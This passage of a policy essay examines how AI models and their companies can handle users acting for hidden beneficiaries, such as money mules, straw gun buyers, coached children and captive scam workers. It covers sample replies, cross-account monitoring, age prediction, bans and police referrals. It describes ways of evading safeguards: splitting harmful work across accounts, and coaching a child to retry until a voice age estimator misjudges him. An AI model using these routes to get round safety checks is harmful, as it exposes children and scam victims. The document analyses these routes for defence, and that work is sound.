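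A bigger problem is that people stop reading warnings they see too often. The middle range should therefore cover only specific schemes that the model can explain in a few sentences, not every request that involves money or danger. Coaches can also tell people to expect the warning, as Ruth's fraudster did. For someone who has been coached, a description of how the scheme develops may work better than a general caution because she can compare it with what happens to her over the next week, though no trial has tested this.

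For the job seeker, the reply might be:

> Jobs where you receive money in your own account and send it on are a common cover for money laundering. I can't tell whether yours is one. If it is, you could lose your account or be prosecuted, even if you thought the job was real. The safest thing is to stop forwarding money, keep all messages and receipts, and call your bank on the number on your card.
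>
> The bank will probably ask whose money this is and whether anyone told you how to describe it. Do you know? Here's a draft that sticks to what you've told me, with gaps for you to fill in. Consider getting legal advice before you send it.
>
> *I started a remote job with [company] on [date]. My employer asked me to receive payments in this account and forward them. I [know / do not know] the people who sent the money. I have kept the messages and can show them to you.*

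This follows the Spec's example of a user who wants to forge a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The model declines to help with the forgery but offers other ways to speed up the claim. Likewise, it helps the job seeker with her bank but does not invent a business reason for the transfers.

A complicit mule could copy the draft to sound innocent. But anyone who sends it offers to show the bank the messages, which a complicit mule may not want to do. More seriously, a truthful letter could hurt an innocent person. Her bank may close the account anyway, and police could later use her statement against her, which is why the reply mentions legal advice. A false letter would probably leave her worse off, because it would make her look as though she had known all along.

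For the woman asking about a gun, the model can answer the question and include the warning in the explanation:

> You can buy it from a licensed dealer. You'll need to bring government photo ID, fill in federal Form 4473 and wait for the background check. Some states have extra steps, which I can explain if you tell me where you live. The form asks whether you are the actual buyer. You are if you're paying for the gun and keeping it, even if someone else helped you choose it. You can also buy it as a genuine gift for someone who can legally own a gun. But if someone else is giving you the money for it, they need to buy it themselves, and it would be a felony for you to say you're the actual buyer. Buying for someone you have reason to think can't legally own a gun can mean up to 15 years in prison. You can change your mind at any point before you sign.

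The model could give the same reply if she hadn't mentioned a boyfriend. Someone who picked the gun herself would lose a few seconds reading it and learn something about the form. A straw buyer who already knows the law would learn nothing useful, because the form also shows which answer she needs to give. A buyer who thought she was only saving her boyfriend some paperwork would learn that she could go to prison for it.

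### Help with ordinary requests without asking why

When an answer would add little harm even if misused, the model should help. It shouldn't ask a carer why she wants to know about her father's pills, or ask who wrote the questions a tenant's interpreter sends. If a full answer adds 2 units of harm instead of 100, with the example's other figures unchanged, full help is the best choice until about one sender in 11 has a harmful beneficiary.

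Most of the documented misuse consists of ordinary requests. Nearly all of Okindo's questions about house prices and the translated small talk in OpenAI's reports would get through. This is a large gap, but questioning people would do little to close it. A model that asked every user why they wanted a message translated would annoy huge numbers of travellers and families, and a trafficked worker with a supervisor behind him could not answer honestly.

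Whether a request is ordinary can depend on the rest of the conversation. Translating "How was your day?" is harmless on its own, but it can be part of a scam if the user has also pasted in a script that says when to introduce a fake investment, or asked the model to invent a wealthy cattle rancher who will win a stranger's trust. Those requests are themselves evidence of fraud, so the model should stop helping with it and doesn't need to guess anything about the person typing.

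The rule also means that a model shouldn't treat a user's ignorance as suspicious. If the model needs more information to answer correctly, such as the dose of each pill, it should ask.

### When the recruiter reads the reply

Someone other than the requester may also read the answer. In a harmless example from the Spec, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The model should answer in a way that doesn't spoil the belief, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. When the requester is an intermediary, the other reader may be a recruiter, a violent partner or the boss of a scam compound.

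A reply should therefore be safe for the requester if the beneficiary sees it. "It sounds as though your boyfriend is forcing you to do this" could be dangerous, because it suggests that she has complained about him. A general statement about what the form asks doesn't suggest that, and it could give her a reason to back out that doesn't sound disloyal, such as "it says I'd go to prison." Similarly, the 13-year-old can tell his contact that the assistant refuses everyone. Advising him to show an adult the messages is riskier if the contact reads the reply, but omitting that advice would leave him to deal with the contact alone.

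Refusals are hardest to justify when somebody will be punished for them. When a captive worker asks a model to write a scam message, no reply protects everyone, because refusing may add to the worker's suffering and complying may lead somebody else to lose their savings.

The model should still decline when the fraud is plain. If a claim of captivity were enough to get help, bosses would tell every worker to make it. But the model can decline briefly, without a lecture, an accusation or any mention of trafficking that could alarm a supervisor. It shouldn't fake a technical fault, even though this might protect the worker, because users need to be able to trust what it says about itself.

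If the worker himself writes that he is being held, he has decided that it is safe enough to say so. The model should then help him find an embassy or an anti-trafficking organisation, and remind him that others may be able to read the conversation. The usual advice is to keep evidence, and a saved chat could later help prove that he was forced, but it could also get him hurt if his captors find it. He knows more than the model about who checks the computer, so the model should explain the risks of keeping and deleting the chat and leave the choice to him.

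The model should not contact the police on its own initiative. In one of the Spec's examples, a user is frightened of someone outside their home, and the model would overstep by announcing that it is calling the police. Such an announcement could be much more dangerous for a person whose coercer might be reading.

### Assistants that can pay or buy

When an assistant can spend money, the most useful check comes just before it does. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can buy things with a card stored in a digital wallet, and according to OpenAI's *release notes*, approving a purchase does not by itself confirm the order. If the job seeker told such an assistant to forward every payment she received, minus her commission, the assistant would be doing the mule's work itself. But it might also see that the money arrived an hour ago from a stranger and is about to go to a new recipient, which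 is better evidence than anything she has been coached to say. It can also hold the payment while she thinks or calls her bank. OpenAI already tells models to agree on spending limits and on when to stop for approval, to prefer reversible steps, and to consider whether the other party is trustworthy. The user's approval isn't enough, because a coached user will give it, and OpenAI warns that people asked to confirm trivial steps may start confirming everything automatically. The assistant should therefore interrupt only for patterns such as rapid forwarding to a new recipient, and describe the scheme the transfer resembles instead of asking whether she is sure.

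## What can monitoring across conversations and accounts add, and what should follow a flag?

A model translating small talk for one worker in a scam compound has almost no chance of detecting the compound. But his supervisor may have given fifty other workers the same script, and the company that runs the model can compare their accounts. Banks find money mules in much the same way, by looking at many payments together.

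### What only the company can see

A beneficiary can split harmful work among several requesters, so that no single conversation contains much to object to. The most useful clue is probably the same unusual text arriving from apparently unconnected accounts. Many people want help with a cover letter, but two strangers are unlikely to ask in nearly the same words for messages from a lonely cattle rancher who got rich on cryptocurrency. Other clues include a device or payment card shared between accounts, or a sudden change in use, as when a student who mostly asked about algebra starts translating flirtatious messages all day. Other companies sometimes pass on a tip, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian scam network.

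All of these clues can have innocent explanations. People share computers in families, libraries and homeless shelters, so a rule against shared devices would most hurt those who can't afford their own. Teachers give whole classes the same prompt, and the student may have met somebody abroad. A company therefore needs several clues that point the same way before it does anything drastic.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that some risks become clear only across several conversations. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review whatever the tools flag, together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company's investigators start with leads from detection tools, colleagues, partner organisations or public information. They work out what the user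 was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it, and then ban the accounts. If a hidden beneficiary is behind the activity, the banned accounts may belong to the people working for him.

Once investigators have linked a group of accounts, routine office work can expose the operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members had ChatGPT polish their work reports, and those reports revealed how they thought about staying hidden. Some messages may be automated, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompts with an automated chatbot.

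These reports cover only operations that the companies caught, so they can't show how many the monitoring misses. One company also sees only part of what a group does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. Many people reach a model through another company's app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks app developers to send a "safety identifier" with their users' requests, which helps OpenAI detect abuse by a particular user.

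### Finding patterns without reading everyone's chats

A company can compare accounts without having staff read them all. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a language model summarises conversations and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of groups that are large enough to hide any individual. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce search engine spam, though the individual conversations did not necessarily break its rules.

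A scam script used by hundreds of workers could show up in the same way. The 13-year-old with one online contact would not, because the minimum group size that protects everyone's privacy also hides him. Acting on a suspicious group eventually requires looking at particular accounts, and privacy then depends on who may look and what they may do with what they find.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies can monitor users and respond to flags. Companies may collect only the personal data their purpose requires, and generally may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone affected by such a decision can usually demand that a human review it. Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant enough for most people, but it could be for someone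 whose work depends on it.

### Predicting who is a child

Age prediction is the most widespread example of a company inferring something about a user from the whole account. OpenAI started rolling it out in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals that include how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about.

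If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, it can move the account into ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual role play. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Like other fixed limits, this rule works well when someone has coached a child to ask.

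It works only if the system recognises him. OpenAI's system at times mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be around 12 million people, though the system may have improved since. There is no matching figure for adults mistaken for teenagers, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the system's precision.

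A good share of the flags could still be correct, because teenagers are far more common than intermediaries. Suppose that the system recognises 88% of users under 18, that one user in ten is under 18, and that the system also flags 5% of adults (the last two figures are invented). Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 88 teenagers and 45 adults, so about two flags in three would be correct. If a test for intermediaries had the same error rates, nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

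Other companies seem to have done less. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, in which researchers posed as users of different ages and asked each chatbot to guess their age. When the supposed child had stated an age, birthday or school year, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. With only indirect clues, such as a question about a cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the chat went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although the companies' policies generally barred children under 13. Some insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language. The experiments took place around the turn of the year, about when OpenAI's rollout began, so ChatGPT may do better now.

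Intermediaries pose an extra problem because their words are often somebody else's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system that has to link every clue about age to the current speaker rather than to a parent, a child or a quoted text. Without this step, a system will take a 13-year-old who pastes in a grown man's questions for a grown man. On a test set of Chinese dialogues, the method raised a combined measure of precision and sensitivity by about six percentage points over asking the model directly. But the dialogues were synthetic and half of the test speakers were minors, so it could do worse among real users.

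Estimating age from voice isn't an easy solution either. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models on recordings of 278 children aged 5 to 11. Depending on the model and the recordings, the models judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers. In tests with background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong only 6% of the time, but when asked 27 times about each child, it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once. A coach could therefore tell a child to keep trying until the model judges the child to be over 13.

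The same study shows how badly such a system can fail without anybody noticing. A faulty version of a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which then estimated the children's average age at 37 and described their voices as mature and adult. There was no error message, and the researchers spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise, before they found the fault.

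### How adults get out of teen mode

When OpenAI moves an adult into the teen version of ChatGPT, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They verify through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone verifies, OpenAI stops predicting their age. Users can also object by email.

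This is fairly quick for someone with a passport and a camera, but harder for a person whose trafficker holds her passport or a young adult who looks 16. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by the US standards agency NIST in which even the best facial age estimates in 2024 were off by an average of three to five years for teenagers. KGI's *Age Assurance Briefing Slides February 2026* (2026) reports false rejection rates above 10% for checks against commercial and government records.

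Some adults object to having to prove their age at all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from users who had to give up more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers them worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. By contrast, AVPA, which represents the age-checking industry, argues in *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (2026) that guessing ages is too easy to get round. AVPA would benefit from stricter checks, but the 12% figure gives its argument some support.

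### Is this protection or profiling?

A company can use age predictions to protect teenagers without treating them as suspects, but using the same predictions to decide whose conversations to investigate would be profiling. Users can't see how a company uses these predictions. A sensible rule would be to use them in safety settings but not in any suspicion score. A reviewer may need to know that a flagged user is 14, but only to choose a gentler response.

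The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13 on services aimed at children, and on other services if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. This gives companies a reason not to check whether users are children, since finding out would bring duties they might otherwise avoid. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* argues that what a child discloses in a chat should count as actual knowledge, and asks regulators to clarify this. State legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026).

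Stewart and colleagues point out that none of the main laws on children's online safety in the US, the EU or Britain sets an acceptable error rate. They also note that California's 2022 design code, which companies have fought in court, lets a business either estimate its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. A model should withhold the most dangerous details from everyone, whatever their age. But age prediction is easier to defend for role play or frank questions about sex, where adults would lose a lot if they were all treated as children.

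### What should follow a flag?

A flag means only that something needs a closer look. The company's next step matters more to an intermediary than how the company found the account. The options differ mostly in how much they hurt someone who turns out to be innocent.

| Response | What it could achieve | Main risk for an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | Warns someone who doesn't know the scheme | A recruiter reads it too |
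| Limit on one capability | Stops payments or bulk messages but leaves everything else | Loss of a tool needed for honest work |
| Human review | Takes account of context that software misses | A stranger reads private conversations |
| Referral to a support service | Offers help from people who can check the facts | A violent partner or captor notices |
| Ban | Stops the account at once | Punishment, loss of evidence, no help |
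| Referral to police | Can reach the beneficiary | Arrest of the person who typed |

Limiting a single capability after a flag seems underused. If the job seeker's assistant stops forwarding payments but still helps her look for other work, a mistaken flag causes her only a delay. Banks can rarely be this selective, because freezing a money mule's account also cuts off her salary.

OpenAI uses graduated responses for some kinds of abuse. People who seek child sexual abuse material from ChatGPT may get a warning, then a temporary suspension or permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). When users keep returning to violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A coached child could face these measures too. Ending his chat stops the answers,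 but unless the message tells him where to get help, it leaves him alone with the person coaching him.

A parent might be able to help. Constantin reports that, since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, and that the company is working on alerts for pauses. Parents can't read the conversations, which protects the teenager's privacy. But an alert about violence that doesn't mention a stranger could lead a parent to punish a child who needs protecting. The alert could neutrally suggest that the parent ask whether anyone else was involved.

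Bans are easy to evade. OpenAI says it may close a banned user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. But Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Evading a ban is presumably even easier for a scam boss with staff and spare phones. Closing one worker's account may delay the boss by a few minutes and get the worker beaten. Closing a whole network at once, as OpenAI did in Cambodia, at least interrupts the business.

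### When should a company call the police?

The Tumbler Ridge case has shaped the current rules on police referrals, although nothing suggests that a hidden beneficiary was involved. OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's account in June 2025. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police because, as it later wrote to Canada's AI minister, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The 18-year-old suspect allegedly killed eight people in February 2026.

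After the shooting, OpenAI promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time. By April, its policy was to notify police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The criteria were flexible, and mental health experts advised on difficult cases. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or any earlier figure for comparison.

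Anthropic faces similar complaints. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company reported two users to police within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive, without publishing a threshold for such reports. A published threshold would help users know what to expect, but it would also tell coaches what to avoid, though only roughly if the company kept it general.

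IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI. When police contacted the woman, she had screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and got eight years' probation.

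In the other case, police in Brazil held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies it, and as far as Rijo reports, no court has settled the matter. His lawyer objects that OpenAI passed on the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read the Florida records also saw only one side of the conversation.

Sending the police only the user's messages would be especially misleading when the user is an intermediary. If the child pastes in a stranger's questions, they look like his own. The full exchange might show that he didn't understand the words, or that he stopped when the model explained the danger. A company that refers such a case should send both sides of the relevant exchanges, mark the passages that seem to come from someone else, and say plainly that another person may be directing the user. The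 police would then have a reason to look for the stranger instead of only seizing the boy's laptop.

Lowering the threshold could catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge suspect, but it would also send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Without outcomes for the 200 referrals, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has got the balance right. Most mules and scam workers won't meet a threshold based on imminent violence. It is usually better to refer them to a support service, where a mule can ask for advice without starting a criminal case against herself.

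### Should companies ban people who were forced?

The Council of Europe's 2005 convention against trafficking requires states to make it possible not to punish victims for unlawful acts they were compelled to commit. Lawyers call this the *non-punishment principle*. It doesn't give victims general immunity, and countries apply it differently. In England and Wales, the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives adults a defence if their exploitation compelled them to act and a reasonable person in their place would have had no realistic alternative. Children don't have to prove compulsion, but the defence doesn't cover many serious crimes, whether the defendant is an adult or a child.

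In *V.C.L. and A.N. v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered two Vietnamese teenagers whom British police had found at cannabis farms and who had been convicted of drug offences. The court held that once there is a credible suspicion that a suspect has been trafficked, a qualified person should assess them promptly, and prosecutors should as far as possible wait for that assessment before deciding whether to charge.

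The principle applies to criminal penalties imposed by states, so it doesn't forbid AI companies from closing accounts. A company also can't leave a scam running because captives operate it, since the people losing their savings are victims too. But two of the reasons for the principle also apply to bans. Punishing victims makes them afraid to ask for help, and it does nothing to the person who forced them.

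A company can respect both by separating the decision to stop an activity from any judgement about the person. It can close the scam accounts immediately and still let a freed worker open a personal account later. It should be reluctant to share his name or face with other companies, since a shared warning could keep counting against him, as a Cifas marker can. It should keep the conversations for a reasonable period in case he needs them as evidence.

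Appeals would also need to change to suit people who were coerced. OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, but a captive can't write to customer support, and by the time he is free he may have lost access to the email address. Appeals based on coercion should not have a short deadline, and an anti-trafficking organisation should be able to file one for him. Bosses might tell everybody to claim coercion, but they would gain little, because a successful appeal would give one person an ordinary account and would not restore the scripts or the network.

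When a company finds signs of forced labour, it should tell an anti-trafficking organisation as well as the authorities. Police in some places may be slow or corrupt, and a careless tip could reach the captors before it reaches anyone who wants to help. OpenAI shared signals from the Cambodian case with industry partners and "relevant authorities", without naming them.

### How could an outsider judge the system?

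OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures. Its existing transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, shows that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and that the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. The page gives no count of OpenAI's voluntary referrals over violence.

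The most basic missing figure is precision, the share of reviewed flags that prove correct, reported separately for scams, violence and anything else the company looks for. To avoid bias, reviewers should judge some cases without knowing that the system flagged them. They should also review a random sample of unflagged accounts to estimate how many cases the system misses.

Successful appeals are easy to misread as a measure of how often bans are wrong. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, 200 people appeal, and 100 of them win. The company could say that it reversed only 1% of its bans, while a critic could say that it was wrong half the time. Neither figure is the error rate, because people who are frightened, ashamed or still captive don't appeal. If independent reviewers re-examined 500 randomly chosen bans and found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be within three percentage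 points of 10%.

Comparing groups is harder, since a company that wants to avoid profiling shouldn't record everyone's race. It can instead run test accounts that differ only in dialect or stated background, or ask volunteers to share such details. The comparison should cover notices, pauses and requests for ID as well as bans. For age prediction, the company should publish how often the system mistakes adults for children and children for adults, and say how it counts cases where the system gives no answer. Stewart and colleagues found that one model's error rate was 42.5% if they ignored such cases, 15% if they treated the speakers as children, and 80% if they treated them as adults.

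The hardest thing to measure is what happened to the people the company flagged. A survey some months later could ask whether they got help, lost work, heard from the police, or went back to the person who had sent them. Many wouldn't answer, and the company would have to be careful not to contact someone whose captor reads their messages. Support organisations could collect some of this information from the people who reach them, as they did for the mules in the Home Office study. The company could then compare outcomes for users it notified and users it banned, preferably after choosing between the two responses at random when reviewers couldn't decide.
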